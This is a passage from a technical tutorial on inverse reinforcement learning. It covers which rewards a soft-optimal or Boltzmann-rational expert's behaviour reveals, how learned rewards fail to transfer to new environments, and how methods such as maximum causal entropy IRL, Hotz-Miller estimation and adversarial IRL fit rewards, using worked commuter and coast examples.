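$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R_1(s,a,s')]=\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R_2(s,a,s')].$$

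In the commuter's problem, where the first train is on time 80% of the time, we could add a pleasure worth five minutes when it is on time and an annoyance worth 20 minutes when it is late. The average change is $0.8(5)-0.2(20)=0$, so a commuter with this added reward takes the connecting route exactly as often as one who cares only about journey time. Redistribution can also assign any reward to an outcome that never happens.

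The formula for compatible rewards does not show this freedom, because it uses rewards already averaged over next states. The freedom is harmless while the transition probabilities stay the same, but it matters a great deal when applying the reward in a different environment.

### How much each expert model reveals

Skalse and Abate worked out which rewards an observer with perfect knowledge of the policy could not tell apart under each of three behavioural models. For both soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts, these are the rewards that differ only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution.

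The Boltzmann-rational case follows from nearly the same derivation. The expert's most frequent action in each state has the highest $Q^*$, so comparing every other action with it gives

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_b\pi(b\mid s)}+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')],$$

where $v$ is again free. The two models leave the same amount of ambiguity, but they do not lead to the same answer. If an observer mistakes the soft-optimal expert in the two-route task for a Boltzmann-rational one, the formula puts the detour ahead by 0.89, when the direct route is really ahead by 0.5.

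When the model of the expert is right, the remaining ambiguity in the reward does not affect how it ranks policies in the expert's environment. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, next-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A softmax expert whose temperature is known also fixes the reward's scale, so it reveals slightly more than the ranking.

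An optimal expert reveals much less about its reward. We can construct another reward that fits its behaviour by choosing any new value for each state, then setting the rewards so that the expert's actions achieve those values and all other actions achieve less, by any amount. In the three-action example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit as well as 2, −100 and 1.9.

Even knowing the order of the three actions would not be enough to rank every policy. Under rewards of 2, 1 and 0, always taking the middle action is as good as tossing a coin between the best and the worst. If the middle action were worth 1.5, always taking it would be better. Ranking all policies requires knowing the relative sizes of the differences in reward, which an optimal expert never reveals.

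Knowing the best action in each state is enough to rank all policies, whatever the reward, only when a task has one state and two actions. A policy is then just the probability of one action, so knowing which action is better settles the order. This fails once there is a second state. If an expert always picks the better of two trains and the better of two lunches, we cannot tell whether it would rather take the worse train or the worse lunch. A softmax expert makes fewer mistakes where more is at stake, so we can tell from how often it makes each mistake.

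Larger tasks also have lucky cases. If two of three actions in a one-state task are tied for best, all that matters about a policy is how often it takes the third. But the observer can use this only if the expert reveals the tie. Skalse and Abate's comparison assumes that an optimal expert does so by taking every optimal action some of the time. If the expert always takes the same one, the observer cannot even work out the full set of optimal policies.

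| Expert | What the policy shows in each state | What remains free in the reward | Ranks all policies in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Which actions are best | The value of every state, and how far other actions fall short | Only in special cases, such as one state with two actions |
| Boltzmann-rational | Differences in ordinary Q-values | Potential shaping and next-state redistribution | Yes |
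| Soft-optimal | Differences in soft Q-values | Potential shaping and next-state redistribution | Yes |

### Choosing one reward from the set

A researcher who wants a single reward has to bring in something besides the policy. Economists usually fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In Rust's study of bus engines, Kang explains, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the researcher specifies its cost in advance. If $a_s$ is the anchor in state $s$, rearranging the formula for compatible rewards gives

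$$v(s)=r(s,a_s)-\alpha\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a_s].$$

Everything on the right is known except $v$. This is the ordinary Bellman equation for a policy that always takes the anchor action, so it has a single solution, which determines the rewards of all the other actions.

Researchers often set the anchor's reward to zero for convenience. This is harmless for ranking policies in the same environment, since some compatible reward always has this property. But the result is the expert's true reward only if the anchor's true reward is zero in every state.

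A fixed number of steps can sometimes replace the anchor, provided the rewards do not change over time and the observer knows the value of each final state. On the last step, the expert has no further choices to plan for, so the log ratios show differences in immediate reward. One step earlier, they also include the value of the states that come next, so the change between the two steps shows how those states compare. Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a single constant if the expert can reach every state in the same number of steps and its actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. If the rewards can change over time, they are again determined only up to a free number for every state, now at every step.

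*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses least squares to select one reward from the set of compatible rewards. The paper describes the result as a representative of that set, not as evidence that the other rewards are wrong.

### Actions the expert almost never takes

These results all assume that the observer knows the expert's policy exactly, but in practice the observer has only a record of the expert's choices. The obvious estimate of an action's probability in a given state is the fraction of visits to that state on which the expert took the action. Cao and colleagues note that this fraction converges to the true probability as the record grows, but the reward depends on the logarithm of the probability, which is very sensitive to error when the probability is small.

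The table uses the three-action example again, with a log of 10,000 choices and a known temperature. The last column is the standard error of the estimated difference between the best and worst actions. The true difference is 2.

| Inverse temperature | Best / middle / worst action | Expected number of worst actions | Error in the estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.7% / 33.2% / 30.1% | 3,006 | 0.25 |
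| 1 | 66.5% / 24.5% / 9.0% | 900 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 95.0% / 4.7% / 0.24% | 24 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% / 0.005% / 0.0000002% | 0.00002 | No usable estimate |

At an inverse temperature of 10, the expert takes the worst action about twice in a billion choices and the middle one about once in 22,000, so a log of 10,000 choices will probably contain only the best action. The most informative expert in the table fairly often takes an action other than the best. A very noisy expert is less useful because the observer multiplies any error in the log ratio by the temperature, which is 10 in the top row.

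An action that never appears in the log has an estimated probability of zero, and so an estimated reward of minus infinity. A common remedy is to add one to every count. If the log contains the best action 10,000 times and no other actions, this makes the estimated rewards of the middle and worst actions both about 0.92 below that of the best. The true gaps are 1 and 2, and the 0.92 comes entirely from the length of the log and the decision to add one.

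What the log does support is a bound. If an action never appears in $N$ choices, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about $3/N$. Its reward must then be lower than that of the best action by at least

$$\alpha\log\frac{N}{3}.$$

For 10,000 choices at an inverse temperature of 10, this is 0.81, and ten times as much data would raise it by only 0.23. So the observer still learns only an inequality, as with an optimal expert, but this one has a margin. At an inverse temperature of 100, the observer can infer from the same log only that the other actions are at least 0.08 worse. The advantage of a softmax expert over an optimal one therefore shrinks as the expert gets better at the task, which is a problem for methods meant to learn from skilled experts.

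Statistical guarantees for reward learning treat rare actions differently. *Efficient Inference* assumes that every action's probability stays above some positive minimum. Belomestny and colleagues first estimate the policy and then reconstruct the reward from it. They weight errors by how often the expert visits each state and takes each action, so even a large error about an action that the expert takes twice in a billion choices adds almost nothing to the total.

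This is reasonable for imitation, where those actions hardly ever come up. It works less well for ranking all policies, because a policy that often takes the expert's rare actions is scored with the least reliable estimates. With a realistic log, the ranking is trustworthy mainly for policies that resemble the expert's.

A related problem arises when the expert is nearly indifferent. Skalse and Abate show that, for any behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to inferring a completely different reward. Consider an expert at a temperature of 1 choosing between actions worth 0.001 and 0. It takes the better action 50.025% of the time, so after 10,000 choices there is still an almost even chance that it has taken the worse one more often, which would lead an observer to infer the opposite preference.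 Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which real experts are unlikely to have. In this example, acting on the wrong preference would also lose at most 0.001 in reward per choice.

### States the log does not cover

A softmax expert eventually tries every action available to it, so unlimited data leaves out only the states it cannot reach. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the observed behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to the reward at states and actions that the expert reaches with probability zero. When the number of actions is finite, no other policy can reach those states from the same start either, so their rewards cannot affect the ranking of policies.

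Finite logs have gaps that do matter. In the two-route task at a temperature of 0.1, the expert takes the detour on 2.6% of its trips. A log of 30 trips has a 45% chance of containing no detours, and such a log holds no information about how the four actions at B compare. Even if the observer knew the exact probability of the detour, they could infer only the combined value of taking it and continuing from B.

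To fill such gaps, researchers usually restrict the form of the reward, for example to a weighted sum of features, so that the expert's choices in the states it visits provide evidence about the reward in other states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that estimates of such weights can converge quickly even if the expert does not visit every state. Their guarantee does not cover changes to the weights that would not affect the expert's behaviour.

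## Using the learned reward in a different environment

Every compatible reward ranks policies correctly in the environment where the expert acted, but not necessarily in a different one. This is a problem because one of the main reasons to learn a reward instead of copying a policy is to cope with changes in the environment.

The reward $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$ shows how badly transfer can fail. At a temperature of 1, it explains a soft-optimal expert perfectly. Suppose we give it to a soft-optimal planner in a new environment, with any transition probabilities and any discount factor, and guess that every state has a soft value of zero. Then

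$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[0]=\log\pi(a\mid s),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=0.$$

The guess solves the soft Bellman equation, and the solution is unique when $\gamma<1$. The planner's policy is therefore $e^{Q-V}=\pi$, which is the same as the old policy no matter how much the environment has changed.

At a temperature of four minutes, the commuter takes the connecting route 73% of the time, and the log-policy reward is $4\log\pi$, which is −1.25 for the connecting route, −5.25 for the direct train and zero for the second leg. If the first train starts running late half the time, a commuter who cares about journey time will take the connecting route on only 22% of mornings. A planner with the log-policy reward will still take it on 73% of mornings, even if the first train is late every day.

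Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, derive how a reward must change for a soft-optimal agent to keep its policy when the transition probabilities change from $P$ to $P'$:

$$\bar r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P'}[V(s')].$$

In the new environment, the agent's actions lead to better or worse states than before, which gives it a reason to adapt. The correction cancels that reason. The log-policy reward needs no correction because it makes all states equally valuable.

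*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that the log-policy reward correctly predicts how the expert would respond to losing some of its actions, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. In the two-route task at a temperature of 1, closing one of the four routes out of B lowers the probability that the expert takes the detour from 71% to 65%, under both the true reward and the log-policy reward.

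### Why a small change can cause a large error

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises whenever the transition probabilities differ, even for one action in one state. Perfect knowledge of the expert's old policy then does not guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies in the new environment. To measure the error, they remove potential shaping, next-state redistribution and scale from each reward, then take half the distance between the resulting rewards. This distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1, the maximum, if they rank them in exactly opposite orders. For any change in the transitions, the rewards compatible with the expert's old policy include pairs whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

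Next-state redistribution causes this. Suppose the commuter's first train is on time 79% of the time instead of 80%, which adds 0.3 minutes to the average journey. The observer cannot rule out that the commuter also enjoys catching the connection as much as saving 100 minutes, and hates missing it as much as losing 400. These feelings cancel under the old timetable, since $0.8(100)-0.2(400)=0$. Under the new one they come to $0.79(100)-0.21(400)=-5$, which is enough to make the direct train the better choice. Stronger feelings would have a larger effect, and reversing their signs would make the connecting route look better.

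This worst case depends on allowing absurd rewards. The error in the example is one hundredth of the 500-minute gap between the two feelings. An observer who assumes that nobody cares that much about a connection can bound the error, and a smaller change in the timetable gives a smaller bound.

If the discount factor changes, potential shaping causes the error, because its terms cancel along a path only under the discount factor used to learn the reward. If we learn with $\gamma_1$ and plan with $\gamma_2$, shaping leaves an extra reward of $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\Phi(s')$, positive or negative, each time the agent enters a state $s'$. The potential $\Phi$ can be any size, so the error again has no limit. Skalse and Abate exempt only trivial environments, where the choice of action never affects the next state.

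For example, suppose an expert decides each day whether to spend the next day on the coast or in town. A day on the coast has a reward of 1, a day in town has a reward of 0, and the softmax temperature is 1. The expert faces the same choice in both places, so the soft value of the coast is 1 higher than that of the town, and the log odds of choosing the coast equal the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the expert chooses the coast 62% of the time.

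An observer cannot tell whether this expert likes being on the coast or likes the act of going there. If a day on the coast is worth $d$, the same behaviour requires an extra reward of $0.5(1-d)$ for choosing the coast. All the rewards in the table fit the expert equally well, but they imply different behaviour with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Worth of a day on the coast | Reward for choosing the coast | Chooses the coast at 0.5 | Chooses the coast at 0.9 |
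|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0 | 62% | 71% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| −1 | 1 | 62% | 52% |
| −3 | 2 | 62% | 33% |

The second row is the log-policy reward, apart from a constant.

### Seeing the same reward in two environments

The most direct remedy is more evidence. Suppose two soft-optimal experts have the same reward and the same known temperature, but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each policy leaves one free function of the state, $v_1$ or $v_2$. The two formulas for compatible rewards must agree, so

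$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\pi_2(a\mid s)}=\big(\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')]-v_1(s)\big)-\big(\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')]-v_2(s)\big)$$

for every state and action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this gives $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknowns.

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[w_1(s')]=w_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[w_2(s')]\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

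has no solutions except those in which $w_1$ or $w_2$ is constant. They prove that two experts in such environments determine their shared reward up to an added constant. Adamczyk and colleagues reach the same condition through potential shaping: the reward stays hidden if some non-trivial shaping in one environment changes it in exactly the same way as some shaping in the other.

The coast example meets the condition. Suppose we also observe a more patient expert, with a discount factor of 0.9, who chooses the coast 71% of the time. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the differences in soft value between coast and town for the two experts. Each expert behaves the same way in both places, so comparing one action across the two places gives a reward difference of $d_1$ from one expert and $d_2$ from the other. These must be equal. Comparing the two actions in one place gives

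$$0.5-0.5\,d_1=0.9-0.9\,d_2.$$

The only solution is $d_1=d_2=1$. This fixes $v$ up to a constant and eliminates every row of the table except the true one.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into one that a computer can check. Let $P^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

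$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

The missing 1 corresponds to the constant. A similar matrix can be used for three or more experts. All 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions passed the test, as did two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often the agent moved at random.

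In practice, passing the test is not enough if the environments are too similar. In the coast example, $d$ is the difference between the experts' log odds divided by the difference between their discount factors. An error of 0.01 in one of the log odds changes $d$ by 0.025 when the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9, but by 1 when they are 0.89 and 0.90. Tiny errors in estimated transition probabilities can also make an inadequate matrix appear to have the required rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second smallest singular value to exceed a threshold proportional to the estimation error.

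It may also be hard to find two experts with the same reward but different patience. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one expert whose environment changes over time. This seems more realistic, provided the expert has had time to adapt and its preferences have stayed the same. These theorems also assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it also depends on the next state, the observer needs enough variety in the transition probabilities to separate the possible outcomes of each action.

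### What no number of experts can reveal

Some preferences never affect a choice. Suppose an expert walks or takes the bus each day, and we observe it in one city where 50% of days are sunny and in another where 80% are. Neither choice affects tomorrow's weather, so both lead to the same future. The log odds of walking in each city show how much the expert prefers walking to the bus in sun and in rain, but not how much it likes sunny days.

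We can confirm this with the value-distinguishing condition. Add a bonus $b$ to both actions on sunny days. If $p_i$ is the probability of sun in city $i$ and both experts have discount factor $\gamma$, let

$$w_i(s)=b\,\mathbf{1}[s=\text{sunny}]+\frac{\gamma p_i b}{1-\gamma}.$$

Then $w_i(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_i[w_i(s')]$ equals the bonus in both cities, although neither $w_1$ nor $w_2$ is constant. So $v$ is still not determined up to a constant, and observing more cities would not help. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the expert's actions. Weather, customer demand and stock prices are common examples.

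The missing information matters only if the new environment lets the expert influence the weather it experiences, for instance by moving to the sunnier city. More precisely, Rolland and colleagues show that observing two experts is enough to plan optimally in a third environment if and only if observing another expert there would not narrow the set of compatible rewards any further.

In the commuter example, an observer sees which route the commuter chooses when the train is on time 80% of the time, and again when it is on time 50% of the time. The observer infers that the connecting route is four minutes better in the first case and five minutes worse in the second. Because this difference changes linearly with punctuality, the connecting route must be seven minutes better when the train is on time 90% of the time, so the commuter will take it 85% of the time. The observer can predict this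 even though the two observations do not determine the four separate rewards.

Rolland and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid where wind pushes the agent. No number of experts could determine the reward, but four experts, each with a different distribution of wind directions, were enough to plan for any other distribution. They also tested a model of a firm that invests under random productivity shocks. Two experts could not determine an unrestricted reward. When the observer knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same two experts determined all three weights exactly.

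### Rewards that depend only on the state

A single expert can be enough if we restrict the reward. If we know that the expert in the coast example cares only about where it is, the extra reward for choosing the coast must be zero, so $0.5(1-d)=0$ and $d=1$.

In general, when the reward is the same for every action in a state, any preference between actions must come from where they lead:

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,b]\big).$$

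Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions of the state whose expected value at the next step, from any given state, is the same for every action. Rolland and colleagues point out that identifying the reward from an expert's behavior under two discount factors in one environment requires the same condition, but the reward may then depend on the action too.

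For deterministic transitions, we can check the condition by drawing a link between any two states that the expert can reach in one step from the same state. The condition holds if the links connect all the states. It fails on a chessboard where every move goes to an adjacent square, because every move changes the colour of the expert's square, so the links only join squares of the same colour. Adding $c$ to the reward on every white square and subtracting $c/\gamma$ on every black one would leave the expert's behaviour unchanged. Allowing the expert to stay where it is would link the two colours, and the condition would then hold.

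Fu and colleagues proposed a condition based on such links in 2018, but Cao and colleagues found it too imprecise about what the actions must do. When transitions are random, links alone are not enough. Suppose that in every state one action leads to a middle state, and the other leads to a left or a right state with equal probability. All three states are linked, but if left, middle and right have values of −1, 0 and 1, the average is 0 under both actions, so the expert's choices cannot reveal these values. Cao and colleagues show that links are enough if each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Kang stresses that this limit applies to adversarial IRL, which tries to learn a state-only reward separately from the shaping.

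If the reward does not change over time, a fixed deadline can replace the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Extending work by Kim and colleagues (2021), Cao and colleagues show that in deterministic tasks a fixed deadline is enough if the expert can stay in its starting state, can reach every state within $m$ moves, and has at least $m+1$ steps.

Data can refute the state-only assumption but cannot confirm it. If the expert chose the coast more often from town than from the coast itself, no state-only reward would fit. Equal odds in both places would fit a state-only reward, but they would also fit an expert that enjoys the trip to the coast.

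### Fixing one action's reward

The economists' remedy of fixing an anchor action's reward doesn't distort the ranking of policies in the expert's own environment. In a different environment, however, the ranking can depend on whether the assumed reward is correct, and it may not be.

In the coast example, suppose a researcher sets the reward for choosing town to zero in both places. This baseline implies that a day on the coast is worth no more than a day in town. The researcher obtains the second row of the table and predicts that a more patient expert will still choose the coast 62% of the time. The correct anchor is 1 on the coast and 0 in town, which gives the correct prediction of 71%.

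*Efficient Inference* generalises the method to fixing the average reward in each state under any chosen policy. A popular version sets the average over all actions to zero, which leads to the same mistake here. The paper also suggests taking the average from separate data that records actual rewards. This is a much better basis for transfer, as is an anchor whose cost appears in a company's accounts.

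### Assuming that the reward is simple

If the reward can change at every step, even a fixed horizon leaves one number undetermined for each state at each step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) choose among the compatible rewards by assuming that the true one is simple in one of two ways.

One assumption is that the reward changes as few times as possible. An algorithm based on this assumption works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the policy. It provably finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. If several rewards fit a period, the algorithm picks one of them. It also needs a lot of data. In a 25-cell grid with 50 steps and five true changes, it found all five from the exact policy or from eight million recorded trajectories, but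 only about one from 200,000 trajectories.

The other assumption is that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features, which the observer does not know in advance. If each column of a matrix holds the rewards for one step, the matrix's rank is the number of features. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead.

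They tested this version by learning a reward from an expert's exact policy in an open grid, then planning with it in two other grids, one with barriers and one with cells that were hard to leave. They scored each plan by the log-likelihood it gave to the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. Planning with the learned reward closed about 94% of the gap between the score for repeating the old policy and the best possible score in the grid with barriers, and 73% in the other. Two earlier methods did worse than repeating the old policy in three of four comparisons. But the true reward in this test was built from two features, so the result does not show how well the method transfers when the reward lacks that structure.

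## Fitting a reward to a soft expert's demonstrations

The best-known way to estimate a reward from demonstrations is maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2010. It starts with a guess at the reward, computes how a soft-optimal expert would behave under that guess, and adjusts the reward wherever this behaviour differs from the demonstrations.

### Matching the expert's feature counts

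Like Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the method describes each state and action by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ and looks for a policy with the same expected feature totals as the expert. Let $\bar\phi(\pi)$ be these totals, or feature counts, for a policy $\pi$, and $\bar\phi_E$ the expert's. Many policies can have the same counts, so the method picks the one with the highest causal entropy $H(\pi)$:

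$$\max_\pi H(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \bar\phi(\pi)=\bar\phi_E.$$

A Lagrange multiplier for each feature brings the constraint into the objective:

$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta)=H(\pi)+\theta\cdot\big(\bar\phi(\pi)-\bar\phi_E\big).$$

For fixed multipliers $\theta$, the term $\theta\cdot\bar\phi_E$ does not depend on the policy, so the best policy maximizes its causal entropy plus its expected total of $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$. This is the soft-optimal objective for the reward $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$ at a temperature of 1. The multipliers are therefore reward weights, and soft value iteration finds the best policy. The resulting reward is in units of the expert's temperature.

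If $J(\theta)$ is the soft value at the start of the task, the largest value of $\Lambda$ for given weights is

$$g(\theta)=J(\theta)-\theta\cdot\bar\phi_E.$$

This is the dual function, and the right weights minimise it. Gleave and Toyer point out that the original problem is not convex in general. The dual function is convex, because it is the largest of many functions that are linear in $\theta$. Its gradient is $\bar\phi(\pi)-\bar\phi_E$, where $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy for the current weights, so each step moves the weights along the difference between the two sets of counts:

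```
theta = 0
repeat:
    run soft value iteration with reward theta . phi(s,a) to get a policy
    follow that policy forward from the start to get its feature counts
    theta = theta + step_size * (expert's counts - policy's counts)
until the two sets of counts agree
```

### A gradient step in numbers

Suppose the log contains 100 trips from the two-route task, 29 by the direct route and 71 by the detour. We use two features, one for finishing directly and one for finishing through B, so the expert's average feature counts per trip are 0.29 and 0.71.

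With both weights at zero, the soft value of B is $\log 4$, and the soft-optimal policy takes the detour 80% of the time, so its counts are 0.20 for the direct route and 0.80 for the detour. Subtracting these from the expert's counts gives $+0.09$ for the direct route and $-0.09$ for the detour. With a step size of 1, these differences become the new weights. Running soft value iteration again lowers the value of B to 1.30 and raises the share of direct trips to 23%.

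| Step | Weight on direct finish | Weight on finish through B | Share of direct trips | Log-likelihood of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.0% | −160.9 |
| 1 | 0.090 | −0.090 | 23.0% | −159.6 |
| 2 | 0.150 | −0.150 | 25.2% | −159.0 |
| Limit | 0.245 | −0.245 | 29.0% | −158.6 |

The final weights put the direct route ahead by 0.49, close to the true 0.5. The weights themselves don't match the true values of 1 and 0.5 because the demonstrations determine only the difference between them. Every trip has exactly one finish, so adding the same amount to both weights doesn't change the probability of any trip.

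### The same method as maximum likelihood

The last column of the table rises at every step because the method is also maximum likelihood for a soft-optimal expert. In a deterministic task without discounting, at a temperature of 1, the log-probability of a trip is its total reward minus the soft value at the start. Averaging over the log gives

$$\theta\cdot\bar\phi_E-J(\theta)=-g(\theta),$$

so raising the likelihood and lowering the dual function are the same thing. The likelihood form also works for rewards that are not weighted sums, such as neural networks, with the gradient of the reward in place of the features. Gleave and Toyer note that the maximum-entropy argument no longer applies to such rewards, although the method still seems to work well.

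With random transitions, the two forms agree only on average. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that on a finite log, the forms differ by an amount due to chance in the outcomes of the expert's actions.

The effect can be large. Suppose we log 100 of the commuter's mornings, 73 of them by the connecting route, and use journey time as the only feature. We would expect the first train to run late on about 15 of the 73, but suppose it ran late on 20. The average journey in the log is then 48.7 minutes. To match that average, a policy has to take the connecting route on only 32.5% of mornings, so feature matching implies that the commuter prefers longer journeys. Maximum likelihood uses only the choices and gives a value of 0.25 for each minute saved, which is correct for a temperature of four minutes. Feature matching gets the sign wrong whenever 18 or more of the trains are late, which happens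 in about a fifth of such logs.

An observer who knows the true punctuality can avoid this error by estimating how often the commuter chooses each route and calculating the expected journey time from those frequencies. Maximum likelihood also works here, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with random transitions the likelihood is generally not convex in the reward, so an optimiser may stop at a poor solution.

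### Planning at every step

Each gradient step requires solving a complete planning problem. Kang explains that this becomes impractical because a grid over the state space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten points in each of six dimensions give a million states, and every sweep of soft value iteration visits all of them.

Economists had faced the same problem earlier. In a 1987 study of bus engines, Rust used a "nested fixed-point" algorithm, in which an outer loop adjusts the reward to raise the likelihood and an inner loop solves the Bellman equation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami et al., 2021) proves that for linear rewards this algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL have the same gradient, and so are the same method.

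Hotz and Miller found a way round the inner loop in 1993. The log already shows roughly what the expert does later, so we can estimate its policy $\hat\pi$ from observed frequencies, called conditional choice probabilities, and value each action as if the expert followed $\hat\pi$ afterwards. For a linear reward this gives

$$Q(s,a)=\theta\cdot F(s,a)+E(s,a),$$

where $F$ is the expected feature total from that action onwards and $E$ is the expected entropy of the later choices. Neither depends on $\theta$, so we compute both once, and fitting the weights becomes an ordinary logistic regression.

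In the two-route task, suppose the 71 detours split 20, 17, 18 and 16 among the four actions at B. The entropy of that split is 1.383, so the detour's value is its weight plus 1.383. The log odds of the detour are $\log(71/29)=0.895$, so the direct route's weight exceeds the detour's by $1.383-0.895=0.488$. Full planning gave a difference of 0.491.

Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) repeat the procedure, using each fitted policy as the next $\hat\pi$. The result converges to the nested fixed-point answer if the first estimate is close enough. In our example, one repetition suffices because the fitted policy gives the four actions at B equal probability.

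Sanghvi and colleagues compared the three methods in small simulated worlds. On a 64-by-64 grid, training took about three hours with maximum causal entropy IRL, under six minutes with the repeated version of Hotz and Miller's method, and under two minutes with the original. All three recovered similar rewards when data was plentiful.

With little data, how well the methods did depended on the features. In a world with only three features (path, obstacle and goal), full planning did much better than the shortcuts, because it needs only good estimates of the expert's feature counts, and a few trajectories were enough for that. The shortcuts need a good estimate of the policy in each state. When every state had its own feature, all three methods did badly until they had about 400 trajectories.

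### Sampling trajectories instead

All of these methods require known or estimated transition probabilities. In the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers avoided this requirement by using the trajectory-level model, which matches the soft-optimal expert when transitions are deterministic.

The normalising constant $Z$, the sum of $e^{\text{total reward}}$ over all possible paths, is hard to compute. Guided cost learning (Finn and colleagues, 2016) estimates it by importance sampling. It draws paths from a policy $q$, trained alongside the reward, and averages $e^{\text{total reward}}/q(\tau)$, where $q(\tau)$ is the probability of the actions along path $\tau$.

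This works only if the policy tracks changes in the reward. In the two-route task at a temperature of 1, $Z$ is 9.3. If $q$ takes the detour on only 1% of trips, there is a 37% chance that 100 samples contain no detour, in which case the estimate of $Z$ is 2.7.

Adversarial IRL (Fu and colleagues, 2017) works with single transitions. It trains a classifier to separate the expert's transitions from those of an imitator, and trains the imitator to produce transitions that the classifier labels as the expert's. The classifier's output has the form

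$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the imitator's policy, $g$ is meant to be the reward and $h$ the soft value. Once the imitator matches the expert, the best possible output is one half everywhere, which requires $f=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Kang stresses that the log-probability of the expert's actions is all that this competition can reveal, and simply counting those actions reveals it too. Splitting $f$ into a reward and a value requires further assumptions, including that the reward depends only on the state.

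Gleave and Toyer report that both methods scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements. In random environments, however, their assumptions fail in different ways.

Guided cost learning inherits the trajectory-level model's taste for risk. Suppose an expert in RiskyPath almost always takes the safe path, and we try to explain this by rewards $x$ for reaching the goal and $y$ for failing. The model gives the safe path a probability of

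$$\frac{e^x}{1.5\,e^x+0.5\,e^y},$$

which is below two thirds for every $x$ and $y$. The only way to fit this expert is to invent a liking for the safe path itself.

In adversarial IRL, $f$ depends on the next state, but the action's log-probability does not. For the commuter, $f$ must be the same whether the first train arrives on time or late, so $h$ must be equal in those two states, even though arriving late adds 30 minutes to the journey. Kang describes a later variant that replaces $h(s')$ with its average under a learned transition model. This removes the contradiction but still does not guarantee a unique reward.

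### Classification followed by regression

More recent methods return to the economists' idea of estimating the policy first. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can do this by predicting the expert's action from the state. The logarithm of its output is already one compatible reward, so the researcher then has to choose which of the compatible rewards to use.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* does this by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy $\mu$. Suppose we set this average to zero. Let $q$ be the ordinary Q-function of $\mu$ when the reward is $\log\pi$:

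$$q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_b\mu(b\mid s')\,q(s',b)\Big].$$

The reward we want differs from $\log\pi$ only by potential shaping, which shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount. Under that reward, following $\mu$ earns zero on average from every state, so an action's Q-value is simply its immediate reward. Removing the shift from $q$ therefore gives

$$r(s,a)=q(s,a)-\sum_b\mu(b\mid s)\,q(s,b).$$

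We can compute $q$ by repeated regression on the logged transitions. In each round, we fit a regression to predict the right-hand side of the equation for $q$, which we calculate from the logged next state and the previous round's estimate. We don't need to solve a planning problem or estimate a transition model.

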